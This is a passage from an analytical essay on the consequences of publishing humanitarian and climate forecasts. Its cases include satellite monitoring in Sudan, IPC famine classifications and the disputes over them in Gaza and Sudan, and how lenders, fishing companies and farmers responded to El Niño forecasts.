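When the Harvard team left in June 2012, it set up a programme to develop such standards, while the Enough Project and DigitalGlobe took over the monitoring. Clements claimed in *Making the World a Witness* that the people behind the project had "changed the course of history". News organisations had cited its work in more than 8,000 articles, and Clooney and Prendergast had shown one report to the American president.

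In 2013, Raymond and colleagues were far more cautious. They had hoped to change what armed groups and governments expected to gain or lose from their actions, but concluded that the evidence so far did not show they had succeeded. They had plenty of news coverage and evidence of atrocities, but could not get governments to respond quickly or forcefully. This admission is more convincing than the claim about history because they had good reason to defend their own work.

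They also described moving from documenting attacks to predicting them as they learned the army's habits. This forced them to weigh the unintended consequences of publishing, because their audience "included the parties to the conflict themselves". An army learns little from a photograph of a village its soldiers burned last week. But if a warning is published that another village is in danger, its residents may leave, and the soldiers may also realize they have lost the advantage of surprise and attack sooner.

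The staff offered two main explanations for the weak response. One was that governments had their own intelligence, including better satellites, and may have reached different conclusions. The analysts could not check this because the intelligence was secret. If governments already knew what the army was planning, the reports could put them under public pressure but would give them little new information. That would reduce the benefit of publishing without reducing the risk.

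The other explanation was that people saw the project as biased against Sudan's government, a concern the staff thought was reasonable. The project reported abuses by the other side too, such as apparent looting by South Sudanese soldiers at the Heglig oil field. But its founders campaigned openly against President Omar al-Bashir, and police arrested Clooney at a protest outside Sudan's embassy in Washington in March 2012. In the press release for *Siege*, Prendergast also called for a no-fly zone or some other way to stop Sudan's air attacks. Harvard's analysts had written the report independently, but a Sudanese general reading the press release would have seen evidence about his troops next to a proposal to use force against them.

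The project was more useful for recording crimes. The International Criminal Court used its images in investigative documents. In the summer of 2011, its analysts found apparent mass graves in Kadugli while killings there were reportedly continuing. Even if the warning saved no one, such evidence can help prosecutors years later.

### El Fasher under siege

Raymond now runs the Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale University, which has used similar methods in Sudan's current war. Since April 2023 the army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. Caitlin Howarth, who co-wrote the 2012 essay on ethics, also works at the lab. She and Raymond oversaw the lab's report on military aid to the RSF at an Ethiopian army base (Yale Humanitarian Research Lab, 2026).

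The lab has worked more closely with governments than the earlier project did. In 2023 it supported the US State Department during ceasefire talks in Jeddah, and Raymond said mediators could show its evidence to both sides. It also looked for roadblocks and attacked villages to help aid workers reach people. Sharing findings with selected recipients gives analysts more control over who reads them. Raymond still worried about how to let attackers know he could see them "without giving them an intelligence advantage", and he had found no way to measure whether monitoring protected anyone.

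The lab published much of its work on El Fasher, the last large city in Darfur that the army held. The RSF besieged the city for more than 500 days in 2024 and 2025. During the siege, the lab described heavy damage from an RSF attack from several directions. According to the Sudan Tribune, images from 15 September showed at least 18 armed vehicles heading towards the city, and analysts counted more than 70 burial mounds that had appeared within about a week. They also saw large numbers of people trying to leave on foot.

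By then the RSF had been building an earth wall around the city to keep people in. Africa Confidential's *RSF intensifies siege of El Fasher by building barrier* reports that the lab's images showed 31 kilometres of the wall, which formed what the lab called a "kill box" around an estimated 500,000 civilians. Anyone who read the news, including the warring parties, could have known that these civilians were trapped.

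The warnings did not prevent the capture of El Fasher. The UN Security Council demanded in Resolution 2736 of June 2024 that the RSF end the siege, but the siege continued for another 16 months, until the RSF took the city in October 2025. The lab then looked for the large movements of people that normally follow the capture of a city and found none. According to Middle East Eye, it concluded that most civilians were probably "dead, captured or in hiding". Middle East Eye also reported that the lab later used satellite data on burned farming communities to support the allegation that the RSF had deliberately starved the city.

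Publishing the wall's location probably did not help the RSF, which had built it. Reports on people fleeing were riskier, because they could show an attacker which roads to watch, but the RSF already surrounded the city and had fighters on the ground. The main weakness of the warnings was that nobody with enough power acted on them, and greater accuracy or secrecy would not have changed that.

The lab's work on El Obeid, a city in North Kordofan, raises the older problem more directly. Sudan Tribune's *Sudan army fortifies El Obeid as paramilitary forces mass for assault* (2026) describes a June 2026 report in which the lab counted at least 14 army checkpoints and 51 kilometres of trenches and earth banks around the city. This report showed the defences of a city that the RSF was preparing to attack, whereas *Chokepoint* had shown the positions of an army that was blocking civilians' escape.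 Residents and aid workers need to know where the checkpoints are, but the same information is useful to the attackers. The RSF surrounded El Obeid on three sides and could probably see many of the trenches already, so the report may have added little danger, depending on how precisely it showed any gaps in the defences.

### An army's own forecaster

Armies can also use public information to make their own forecasts. In Afghanistan, American and allied intelligence officers used an AI system called Raven Sentry to predict insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres. The military commissioned it for this purpose rather than adapting an aid project. Thomas Spahr, a US Army colonel, described it in the army journal *Parameters* in 2024. The officers developed it with outside experts in 2019 and 2020, as the coalition withdrew troops and lost sources of intelligence on the ground. It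 combined records of past attacks with other unclassified data, including news reports, social media and commercial satellite images.

By October 2020 Raven Sentry was about 70 percent accurate. That figure alone does not show how many attacks it missed. The coalition stopped using the system when it left Afghanistan in 2021.

The Satellite Sentinel Project had to persuade a government to respond to its warnings. Raven Sentry's users had soldiers and aircraft, so they could reinforce a town before an attack or strike the people they believed were planning it. They also kept the forecasts to themselves, so insurgents could not read a warning and change their plans. Sudan's army apparently did this when it moved its helicopters.

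The supply of images has also grown. In 2011 the Satellite Sentinel Project depended on donated images from a company with three high-resolution satellites. By 2023, Raymond said, his team sometimes received more images of Ukraine in a day than it had once received of Sudan in a week or a month. Armies can buy many of the same images, so an aid group can no longer assume that withholding a warning keeps the information from them. Withholding it may still keep the information from a rebel group that cannot afford the images or the analysts, and from the people in the town being watched.

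## Famine warnings and the governments that control food or information

Governments have more control over famine warnings than the armies fighting in Sudan in 2011 had over the satellite warnings. Those armies could read the warnings but could not stop anyone from publishing them, whereas governments decide who may survey a hungry area, and some fund the analysis or help write it. On 23 December 2024, Sudan's government pulled out of the main international hunger-monitoring system, a day before a report that famine was spreading there. The same week, a US-funded group withdrew a famine warning about Gaza at the US government's request.

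### How analysts classify and project famine

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a five-point scale of hunger, run by a partnership of UN agencies, charities and governments that is also called the IPC. The scale goes from minimal hunger (Phase 1) through crisis (Phase 3) and emergency (Phase 4) to famine (Phase 5). Analysts estimate how many people are in each phase and give an area the worst phase that at least 20 percent of its people have reached. If 8 percent of a district's people are in Phase 5 and another 15 percent are in Phase 4, the district is in Phase 4, because 23 percent are at that level or worse.

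For famine, an area must also meet thresholds for malnutrition and deaths:

| What analysts measure | Famine threshold |
|---|---|
| Households with an extreme lack of food | At least 20% |
| Young children with acute malnutrition | At least 30% by weight for height, or 15% by upper-arm measurement |
| Deaths from hunger, or from hunger combined with disease | At least 2 per 10,000 people a day |

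These are rates within one area, so a crisis classified as famine can involve fewer starving people than one that is not. The World Peace Foundation's *Contemporary Famines and Near-Famines* (2025) lists 80,000 people in Phase 5 in South Sudan in early 2017, when there was famine in Leer and Mayendit. It lists 214,000 in Somalia in 2022, when reviewers found only a risk of famine.

Reliable records of deaths are rare in a war, but analysts may still classify a famine "with reasonable evidence" if they have clear evidence for two of the thresholds and can reasonably infer the third. The 2019 edition of the manual also expanded the rules for areas that aid workers can barely reach, according to the current edition (IPC, 2021).

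In most countries, a working group of ministries, UN agencies and charities does the analysis and tries to reach a consensus. A government official often chairs the group. A suspected famine then goes to the Famine Review Committee, a small panel of outside experts. According to an IPC fact sheet (2025), a review can start in four ways: the working group concludes that an area is in famine, the working group fails to agree, the IPC's central office acts on its concerns, or one of the IPC's global partners, such as Oxfam or the World Food Programme, asks for a review. A government therefore cannot prevent a review by blocking a consensus.

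An IPC current classification describes conditions now, using surveys, clinic records, food prices and interviews. A projection gives the most likely phase in the coming months, based on assumptions about fighting, harvests, prices and aid. It has no probability attached, so nobody can score it the way Henningsen scored the UNHCR displacement model. "Risk of famine" is a weaker statement, meaning that famine has a reasonable chance of happening but is not the most likely outcome. The IPC does not let analysts attach a population figure to it.

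The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government set up in 1985, is one of the global partners in the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). FEWS NET's *Integrated Phase Classification* explains that the network uses the IPC scale for both current and expected hunger, but it does its own analysis and does not need the agreement of the government concerned. Its projections often depend explicitly on what an authority does. *Famine (IPC Phase 5) Will Likely Occur in North Gaza*, an alert from November 2024, made its forecast conditional on food supplies remaining blocked, so Israel could prevent the predicted famine by letting in more food.

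People still decide the classifications, but machine learning now supplies some of the evidence. The World Food Programme uses it to estimate how many people are eating too little in places without a recent survey. Researchers have also trained models on news articles to predict IPC phases up to a year ahead. Because such models learn from past classifications, a government that keeps analysts out of the worst-affected areas also keeps the most useful examples out of their training data.

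### The CIA's study of grain and power

Hunger forecasts can show a government how much power its food gives it. After poor harvests in 1972 ran down the world's grain stocks, an office of the CIA assessed the consequences in a report for American officials, *Potential Implications of Trends in World Population, Food Production, and Climate* (1974). The report notes that the United States supplied nearly three-quarters of the world's net grain exports.

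The study considers two scenarios. With normal weather, poor countries would depend more and more on American grain. This would give the United States "additional levers of influence", but would also bring resentment and hard choices about whom to supply. If the climate cooled, as some climatologists then believed it was starting to do, harvests would shrink in Canada, the Soviet Union, China and South Asia but hardly at all in the United States. In bad years, Washington would gain "virtual life and death power over the fate of multitudes of the needy".

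The CIA's *Analytical Study OPR–401 Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* (1974) was an assessment, not a plan to withhold grain. It said the influence would come without any blackmail, and warned that hungry but powerful countries might threaten the United States. A note in the extract published by the State Department says the study was not an official CIA position. The extract contains no evidence that anyone went without food because of the study.

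The study cited a UN projection of 6.4 billion people in 2000, close to the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. But the planet warmed instead of cooling, so an official who had planned around the study's most dramatic scenario would have overestimated American power. The study ended with a call for research into how far the cooling might go. A better forecast would have helped anyone who wanted to build up emergency stocks, but it would have equally helped anyone who wanted to know when other countries would be desperate enough to make concessions.

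### Israel's "Red Lines" calculation

Israel made a much more precise estimate of Gaza's food needs in January 2008. Hamas, the Islamist movement, had seized the Gaza Strip in June 2007, and Israel had responded by limiting imports to what it considered the humanitarian minimum, a policy it called "economic warfare". Defence officials and the health ministry calculated residents' needs by age and sex, arriving at an average of 2,279 calories a day per person. They subtracted the food grown in Gaza and calculated that the rest would fill 106 trucks a day, five days a week.

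Gisha, an Israeli human rights group, went to court to obtain the presentation, "Food Consumption in the Gaza Strip – Red Lines", and won in September 2012 after three and a half years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Israeli military calculated calorie needs of Gazans during embargo* (2012), the military said that the document was only a draft, had never guided policy and was meant to ensure that Gaza did not fall into a humanitarian crisis. The Forward's *Israel Counted Calories in Gaza Blockade Study* quotes a defence ministry official who said that the document had come up in two discussions and "we never made use of" it.

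Gisha's *New Details of Israel's Gaza Food Consumption 'Red Lines' Presentation* (2012) disputes this, because some of the import quotas at the time exactly matched quantities in the presentation. The match counts against the official account, though officials could have taken both sets of numbers from the same earlier work. Gisha also points out that an average of only 90 trucks entered each working day from July 2007 to June 2008. This is 15 percent below the calculated need, but the presentation dates from the middle of that period, so the average cannot show whether anyone followed it.

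Other decisions had little to do with calories. *'We Didn't Want to Hear About Calories'* (Gross and Feldman, 2013) describes how Israel allowed rice into Gaza but refused pasta until the American senator John Kerry intervened. A deputy defence minister ordered three truckloads of melons a week into Gaza to protect prices for Israeli farmers. These cases support the claim that the calorie calculation did not set policy, but they also show that officials weren't simply supplying what people needed.

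The state's defence in court is more revealing than the calorie count. It told the Supreme Court that it had used a different model, which tracked how much food was left in Gaza. Gisha had already obtained the written procedure. For each product, officials took the existing reserves *Y*, added the day's imports *X* and subtracted daily consumption *C*. They divided the result by *C* to get the number of days until the product ran out, which they called "breathing space":

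*D = (X + Y − C) / C*

In an invented example, Gaza has 7,000 tonnes of flour, and in one day it imports 500 tonnes and its residents eat 600, leaving 6,900. Dividing that by the 600 tonnes eaten each day gives a breathing space of 11.5 days. This is below the 20-day warning line for food that keeps well, so officials would have been expected to let in more flour. The line for food that spoils quickly was four days.

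This is a short-range forecast of shortage, and the rule attached to it resembles anticipatory action. But the procedure exempted goods under a policy of restriction and allowed "a policy of deliberate reduction" even below the warning line. The state said it had never authorised this for basic goods, but it did not define basic goods. The record does not establish whether the "Red Lines" presentation had any effect, but it does show that Israel had a system for estimating how close Gaza was to running out of food while it deliberately restricted supplies. An official could use the same estimate to judge when to send more food and how much longer the restrictions could continue.

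Gisha itself concluded that the policy had not caused widespread hunger or lasting shortages of basic foods. The policy harmed people mainly by reducing their incomes. Unemployment in Gaza rose from 26.4 percent to 45.4 percent in a year, and the share of residents who received aid rose from 63 percent in 2006 to 80 percent in 2007. Counting the calories on trucks could not show whether families could afford the food.

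The CIA and Israel's defence ministry both made their own estimates. Aid agencies could not have prevented either by keeping their forecasts secret.

### The withdrawn alert on north Gaza

By December 2024, Israel had been fighting Hamas in Gaza for more than a year and had largely cut off the far north of the territory since October. On 23 December, FEWS NET followed up its November forecast with an alert. According to Common Dreams, FEWS NET blamed a "near-total blockade" of nearly 80 days and judged it highly likely that north Gaza had already passed the famine thresholds for food and malnutrition. It expected 2 to 15 people a day to die of hunger and related illness by early 2025.

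The next day Jack Lew, the US ambassador to Israel, called the data "outdated and inaccurate". He put the number of people still in the area at 7,000 to 15,000, not the 65,000 to 75,000 on which the alert was based, according to JNS's *US envoy to Israel slams Washington-funded report alleging famine in Gaza*. The Israeli government praised him. Within hours FEWS NET removed the alert. The US Agency for International Development (USAID), which funded FEWS NET, told Jewish Insider (2024) that the alert was removed to correct the population data.

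USAID saw the alert before publication and asked FEWS NET to address the uncertainty about population. PBS's *Aid groups concerned after U.S. says it pushed retraction of famine warning* reports that USAID said it asked for the alert to be taken down because FEWS NET had published it without doing so. FEWS NET had written in the alert that its conclusion would hold even if only 10,000 people remained.

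Lew's objection to the numbers was reasonable, because an inflated population makes food supplies look scarcer than they are. A truckload of food that lasts 70,000 people one day lasts 10,000 people a week. But famine thresholds are rates, so a smaller population can still be in famine. FEWS NET's range of deaths seems to reflect this, since the famine threshold is 2 deaths a day among 10,000 people and 15 among 75,000. The error was a good reason to correct the alert and show readers the disputed numbers, but a weak reason to remove it while people might have been starving.

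Kenneth Roth, the former head of Human Rights Watch, said the withdrawal defeated the purpose of having experts whose assessments were "untainted by political considerations". USAID had raised its technical objections before Lew spoke, and the available statements do not prove that it acted for political reasons. But the United States was Israel's main ally and arms supplier, and its government was paying for the forecast and reviewing it while defending a partner blamed in the forecast.

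### Sudan leaves the IPC

Sudan's government objected to a finding of famine in the country. In a letter dated 23 December, the agriculture minister suspended Sudan's participation in the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) system, accusing the IPC of unreliable reports that undermined Sudan's sovereignty, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Sudan drops out of hunger-monitor system on eve of famine report* (2024).

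The IPC published the next day anyway. It found famine in five areas, including Zamzam, a huge camp for displaced people near El Fasher. According to an account on ReliefWeb, the IPC estimated that at least 638,000 people in Sudan were in Phase 5. It also projected that 24.6 million people, about half the population, would face high levels of acute hunger by May 2025.

Sudan's government called the IPC's famine analysis speculative and said it lacked field data, according to JURIST's *Sudan rejects IPC famine report backed by UN News* (2024). The government also said the IPC should have consulted a government team before publishing. A minister said the IPC had not considered Sudan's comments on discrepancies in the report.

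Field data was scarce partly because Sudan's army and its opponent, the RSF, had restricted aid workers' movements. If the IPC had waited for complete data, both sides could have postponed a famine finding indefinitely by keeping surveyors out. The request for consultation was more reasonable, since a ministry may know about a harvest or food delivery that outsiders have missed, but a right to comment on a finding does not include a right to approve it.

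The IPC found famine in Zamzam in August 2024. The Famine Review Committee examined two analyses of the area that summer, one from Sudan's working group and one from FEWS NET. The FEWS NET analysis did not depend on officials in a government at war, so those officials could less easily delay the review.

The reporting continued after Sudan's withdrawal. The World Food Programme's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026) says that in May 2026 the IPC counted nearly 19.5 million people in Phase 3 or worse. The Associated Press' *Sudan's famine risk worsened by conflict, draught and funding shortages, report says* (2026) puts 135,000 of them in Phase 5. An October alert, the IPC's *SUDAN* (2026), used nutrition surveys from Darfur to warn that conditions were getting worse again, with drought across more than half the country. The RSF now holds most of Darfur, so the government in Port Sudan would have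 had trouble stopping those surveys, and the continued reporting does not prove that a government's withdrawal is harmless.

### FEWS NET goes offline

FEWS NET's website went offline at the end of January 2025, about a month after the argument over north Gaza. The new Trump administration had frozen foreign aid and ordered contractors to stop work. The freeze affected thousands of programmes, and there is no good evidence that the administration was targeting famine warnings specifically. USAID closed in July 2025. FEWS NET returned around the middle of that year, and in October 2026 the IPC still listed it as a global partner.

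For several months, the IPC had to work without FEWS NET, whose separate analysis had contributed to the Zamzam finding. This happened without anyone censoring a forecast. FEWS NET had stayed fairly independent of the governments it reported on because almost all its funding came from one other government, and it had no protection when that government stopped paying.

### The Gaza famine finding of August 2025

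On 22 August 2025, the Famine Review Committee concluded with reasonable evidence that famine was under way in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. It projected that famine would spread to Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis, further south, by the end of September. Israel denied there was a famine and demanded a retraction.

Much of the argument was about malnutrition. Screening in Gaza City in July found that about 16 percent of young children were acutely malnourished by arm measurement. Israel accused the IPC of quietly halving its threshold from 30 percent to 15 percent. The IPC replied that the thresholds were for different measurements and that its rules had included both for years. The IPC's reply was more convincing, since the arm measurement normally identifies fewer children. Israel also said the committee had left out July measurements that would have brought the rate below 15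 percent. This objection was more serious, because 16 percent is so close to the threshold that the choice of data matters.

The evidence on deaths was the weakest. Nearly a million people lived in the governorate, so the famine threshold implied close to 200 deaths a day from hunger and disease. Gaza's health ministry had recorded fewer than 300 deaths from malnutrition in the entire war. The committee inferred that the threshold had been reached because the systems for recording deaths had collapsed, and because many people weakened by hunger die of infections and are not counted as starvation deaths. The "reasonable evidence" rule exists for this situation, but relying on it meant asking readers to trust the committee's judgment about deaths, the point that mattered most to the public.

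Israel controlled most of the crossings into Gaza and kept its own count of the aid that entered. Caner (2025), of an Israeli security institute, found that early in the war the UN consistently reported much less aid than COGAT, the Israeli military body that manages the crossings. Officials blamed the UN for the shortages. They told Ynet, in *'Famine?*, that hundreds of aid trucks were waiting at the crossings and that the foreign minister had faulted the UN for not collecting them. Israel's figures may include a truck that has crossed the border long before anyone eats the food on it, so the two sides could report different amounts without either falsifying its count.

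Israeli researchers disagree too. The BESA Center (2026), a research institute, acknowledges severe suffering in Gaza but argues that advocacy has distorted the facts about the war. The Forum for Regional Thinking's *Starvation and Denial* (2026) concludes that Israel planned the starvation and manoeuvred around humanitarian "red lines" as international pressure rose and fell.

In July 2026 the IPC reported that conditions in Gaza were better than during the famine, and credited reduced fighting and Israel's decision to let in more aid (Arab News, *Food insecurity has improved in Gaza, but the gains are fragile*, 2026). COGAT rejected this report too, complaining that the IPC had used flawed methods, ignored data and echoed Hamas (Halabi, *'Severe conditions in Gaza'?*, 2026). The IPC also projected that more than two-thirds of Gaza's people could face acute hunger by the end of the year,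 this time largely because aid agencies were short of money (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Two-thirds of Gaza May Face Acute Hunger by Year-end Despite Improvements*, 2026).

### When secrecy becomes a veto

An agency worried about coercive use of a hunger forecast might decide to publish it only if all its partners agree. In a famine, one of those partners may be the government whose blockade or neglect is starving people, and the rule would give that government a veto. Under such a rule, the December 2024 report on Sudan would probably not have been published. The same problem arises if an agency needs official approval for its data or promises not to publish until its evidence is complete.

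Publishing famine warnings could also help an authority use hunger as a weapon. Most plausibly, a government that wants to apply pressure without facing a famine declaration could let in just enough food to stay below the thresholds for one. Forum for Regional Thinking describes Israeli policy in similar terms. An analysis on ReliefWeb compares the 1,750 calories a day that a new Israeli-backed aid scheme promised in 2025 with the 2,279 in the "Red Lines" presentation. Gross and Feldman argue that Israel reduced international pressure during the earlier blockade by keeping Gaza just above a humanitarian minimum.

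Even if these accounts are right, secrecy would not have helped much. The IPC has to publish its thresholds so that others can check a famine finding. An authority that controls the crossings also has its own figures on food supplies, usually before the IPC does. None of these sources shows Israel or Sudan using an IPC forecast to decide how much food to withhold. The added chance of a coercive response (*q* in the invented road example) looks close to zero for the authority that controls the food.

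The benefit of publishing, *B*, is also uncertain. Sudan was still at risk of famine almost two years after the warning of December 2024, and warnings about El Fasher did not save the city. More food entered Gaza after the August 2025 finding, but there was also a ceasefire that October, so it is hard to attribute the increase to the finding alone. Publishing could also cause people to lose food, because a government that resents a report may refuse visas or expel aid workers. An agency that expects this might reasonably delay a report for a few days to get a convoy through, but it should set the publication date itself.

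A famine warning may give people who don't control the food new information they could exploit. A militia outside a besieged town may not know which warehouse is still stocked or where families will gather for the next distribution. Traders could hoard grain after seeing a projected shortage, and lenders have used drought forecasts to decide which farmers get credit. Agencies can keep warehouse locations and delivery routes private, or share them only with selected partners, and still publish the famine classification and the evidence for it.

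Governments should still see famine findings before publication, because they sometimes catch mistakes. FEWS NET probably overestimated how many people were left in north Gaza. If USAID had been limited to publishing its objection beside the alert, readers would have had the warning and a good reason to doubt its population figure.

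## El Niño forecasts: what lenders and fishing companies did with them

Forecasters publish El Niño predictions for everyone, including banks, fishing companies, governments and subsistence farmers. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied who gained and who lost from these predictions, so the predictions are a useful comparison for forecasts of famine and displacement. Poor people could lose even though nobody meant them harm. For example, a bank that stops lending before a drought protects its money, but may leave its customers unable to buy seed.

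### How the forecasts work

El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every two to seven years and changes rainfall around the world. It often brings drought to southern Africa, north-east Brazil and India, and floods to the coast of Peru. Forecasters track sea temperatures and estimate the probability of El Niño for each three-month season, up to eight months ahead. The estimate for August to October 2015 rose from 46 percent eight months ahead to 99 percent one month ahead, according to *Financial Institutions and Climate Shocks* (Vidaházy, Cisneros and Hinostroza, 2025). *The Application of Seasonal to Interannual Climate Forecasts* (Orlove and Tosteson, 1999) cites a finding that one index of Pacific temperatures accounted for 64 percent of the yearly variation in Zimbabwe's rainfall and 78 percent of the variation in its maize yields. In July 2026, forecasters warned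 that the El Niño then building could be among the strongest on record (IBTimes India, *As a 'Super' El Nino Builds, Asia's Rice Belt Braces*, 2026).

### Peru's anchovy fishery in 1997–98

Peru's fishing fleet caught more than 7 million tonnes of anchovies a year from 1993 to 1996, largely to make animal feed. El Niño threatens this catch because anchovies need cool water. Kenneth Broad, Alexander Pfaff and Michael Glantz studied who in the fishery used forecasts of the 1997–98 El Niño. In a 2002 paper, they concluded that limited access to forecasts, poor understanding of them and unintended reactions could all reduce the benefits. They also argued that whether a forecast benefits society depends on whose welfare is counted: that of workers, companies, consumers, people in different regions or future generations.

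In 1997, according to Orlove and Tosteson, who relied on interviews and written reports, the fish crowded into the remaining pools of cool water near the shore, where boats caught them in large numbers. The government began its August fishing ban several weeks early and set no end date. Fishing companies pushed the government to reopen the fishery, and a research institute they funded predicted a much milder El Niño. Orlove and Tosteson considered the institute's evidence scanty and its readings of American data implausible. The government allowed limited fishing in late October but stopped it again in early January.

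The ban protected future catches at the expense of companies and their crews, though the companies could at least cut their costs in advance. In their 2007 review of equity in climate forecasting, Maria Carmen Lemos and Lisa Dilling cite the Peruvian study to make the point that a forecast of a poor season gives fishing companies a reason to lay off seasonal workers early. A company that dismisses its crew in June instead of September saves three months' wages. The crew may have heard the same forecast, but they can use it only if they can find other work, and nearby boats and processing plants may be cutting jobs too.

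This harm comes from an accurate forecast that the company correctly understands. But the argument is about incentives, and many of the workers would have lost their jobs anyway once the fish disappeared. The forecast itself costs them the pay they would have earned before then.

Peru's geophysical institute, farmers' main source of seasonal forecasts, said that rains in early 1998 would not be above normal. Heavy rains followed, and farmers suffered. President Alberto Fujimori had ignored the quarrelling Peruvian agencies and acted on forecasts that his advisers found on foreign websites. His government reinforced riverbanks and cleared storm drains, mostly in a few cities with many voters and on the north coast, which had flooded in 1982–83. The Ica valley, further south, did not get this protection and flooded. The forecast of a strong El Niño was right but not detailed enough to show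 which valleys would flood.

### Farm credit in Zimbabwe

In September 1997, forecasters from southern Africa and abroad met in Zimbabwe to agree on a single forecast for the region. They gave Zimbabwe a 50 percent chance of below-normal rains from January to March, a 35 percent chance of near-normal rains and a 15 percent chance of above-normal rains. Such forecasts usually define the categories to be equally likely in an ordinary year, so the chance of below-normal rains had risen from about 33 to 50 percent.

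Many people heard a much worse forecast. Anthony Patt, who later ran forecasting workshops in Zimbabwe, writes in an article published by Tudor Rose that the media warned of the "mother of all El Niños" and catastrophic crop failures. He found that many farmers took the forecast to mean there would be no rain at all. Many subsistence farmers planted only a small part of their fields, some by choice and others because they could not get credit.

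Orlove and Tosteson estimate that small farmers planted 20 to 30 percent less land than average and that their yields fell by about 40 percent. If the yield figure is per hectare, their total harvest fell by more than half. Orlove and Tosteson attribute part of the decline to banks that refused loans because they feared farmers could not repay them. The land and yield figures are rough measurements, but the explanation about banks comes from interviews and reports, without loan records to show how many farmers the banks refused. FAO's *ZIMBABWE (11 February)*, a 1998 crop bulletin, attributes the reduced planting to late rains as well as repeated drought warnings.

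Large commercial farmers did much better, coming through the season with little damage. They read the forecasts on foreign websites and in their union's magazine, planted early, switched to hardier crops and stored fodder.

It is hard to say whether the forecast was wrong. Patt describes the summer rains as near normal, while Orlove and Tosteson put rainfall for the whole season at 70 to 75 percent of average. Both may be right, because January and March were wet but December, a critical month for crops, was very dry. Even near-normal rain would not have disproved the forecast, since the forecasters had given it a 35 percent chance.

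Farmers who expected no rain had misread the forecast, but a bank could have read it correctly and still refused to lend. In an invented example, a bank lends a farmer $100 for seed and fertiliser and gets back $130 if the rains are good enough or $50 if they are poor. When the chance of poor rains is one in three, the bank gets back about $103 on average, a small profit. When the chance rises to one in two, the average falls to $90, so the bank stops lending, although there is still an even chance of a decent harvest. Without the loan, the farmer loses a crop if the rains are good but avoids a debt if they are poor.

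Better data from Peru suggest that lenders don't always react this way. Vidaházy and her colleagues used monthly records of loans to businesses of all sizes from 2011 to 2019. They compared lending with changes in the forecast probability of El Niño over the previous six months. During El Niño episodes on Peru's coast, a 10-point rise in that probability made credit grow slightly faster, by about 8 percent of its usual rate. Lenders also raised their ratio of capital, which absorbs losses, to risk-weighted assets by about one percentage point.

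Lenders with larger financial reserves can afford to keep lending through a bad season, which may be what happened in Peru. This doesn't disprove the account from Zimbabwe, because the two studies cover different countries and decades, and total lending could rise even as lenders cut loans to small farms. The records also cover only loans that lenders made, so they leave out farmers whom every bank turned away.

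### Seed distribution in Ceará

In the Brazilian state of Ceará, officials used forecasts to decide when poor farmers could get seed. The state's forecasting agency, FUNCEME, joined a programme called Hora de Plantar ("planting time") in 1989. Farmers received good seed in exchange for part of their harvest, but officials released the seed only after FUNCEME advised that there would probably be enough rain. Officials divided the state into many small zones and set a planting date for each crop in each zone.

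The aim was to keep farmers from wasting seed on early rains that soon stopped, but farmers without seed of their own had to wait even if they disagreed with the forecast. Lemos, who studied forecasting in Ceará, told Orlove and Tosteson that FUNCEME often released its forecasts after people had made their planting decisions.

The table is based on Orlove and Tosteson's account of FUNCEME's record.

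| Year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Drought | Rain was 73% of average; grain production fell 18% |
| 1993 | Normal rains | Drought |
| 1995 | Drought, later softened | Moderate rains; some farmers lost income after planting hardy, low-yield crops |
| 1997 | Below-average rains | Rains started well but stopped in mid-season |
| 1998 | Drought | Severe drought; bean and maize production fell 70%, rice 50% |

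The 1992 result looks impressive because in 1987, when rainfall was similar and farmers had no forecast, grain production fell by 85 percent. Both outcomes were measured, but comparing two years cannot isolate the forecast's effect. Some researchers doubted that the programme could have made so much difference, because many farmers saved their own seed.

The 1993 forecast may have failed for political reasons. People close to FUNCEME said that its climate scientists had expected rainfall well below normal, but that senior officials feared a second drought forecast would hurt the governor. Orlove and Tosteson found this plausible but noted that ordinary forecasting error could also have played a part. If this account is right, farmers lost crops because officials had hidden an accurate forecast.

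By 1998 FUNCEME had lost so much trust that its accurate forecast of drought did little good. Some rain had already fallen, and local "rain prophets", who read signs such as the flowering of trees, expected a normal season. Farmers wanted to start planting, so officials released the seed without waiting for FUNCEME's approval. The drought then destroyed much of the crop.

### Forecasts given directly to farmers

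Later trials tested whether farmers do better when they receive a forecast early and in a form they can use. Patt and his colleagues held yearly workshops in four Zimbabwean farming communities from 2000 to 2004, where they compared the official forecast with farmers' own signs of rain and discussed which seeds to plant. In the two communities that allowed a fair comparison, most farmers who attended used the forecast to change their decisions, compared with only about 10 percent of those who heard it elsewhere.

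Across 495 households surveyed over two years, farmers who used the forecast had harvests 9.4 percent better, relative to their own past harvests, than those who did not. Farmers estimated these yields themselves and chose whether to use the forecast. Better farmers may be more likely to use forecasts, and comparing each farmer with his or her own past reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

A randomised trial in India avoided that problem. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) assigned 250 villages to receive a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive, an offer of insurance, or neither. Farmers who learned that the rains would come earlier than they expected spent over a third more on preparing their farms, according to IGC's *How can better monsoon forecasts help farmers to adapt to climate change?* (2025). Those who learned that the rains would come later than they expected cut the land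 they farmed by nearly a quarter and their fertiliser by about a third, according to Down To Earth's *How accurate long-range forecasts of monsoon onset can be climate adaptation tool*.

The farmers who received bad news made less profit from their crops but did more business outside farming. Across all the villages that received forecasts, an overall index of welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations, which would move an average household from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. This small gain suggests that planting less can be a sensible response for people who have another way to earn money, though many of Zimbabwe's small farmers in 1997 may not have had one.

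India has since applied the idea on a much larger scale. In 2025, its agriculture ministry sent weekly forecasts of the monsoon's local arrival to 38 million farmers in 13 states. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the forecasts combined two AI weather models with a statistical model of what farmers would already expect. In one region, for example, historical averages give a 9 percent chance that the monsoon will arrive in the week after 26 June. If it has not arrived by then, the statistical model raises the chance to 42 percent. The forecasts correctly predicted an unusual dry period early in the summer of 2025.

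Aitken and colleagues measured accuracy, not whether farmers ended up better off. They argue that profits in a single season are a poor test, because a cautious farmer may reasonably give up some profit to avoid the risk of ruin. They prefer to check whether farmers change their decisions, since people who understand a forecast will do so only if they expect to benefit.

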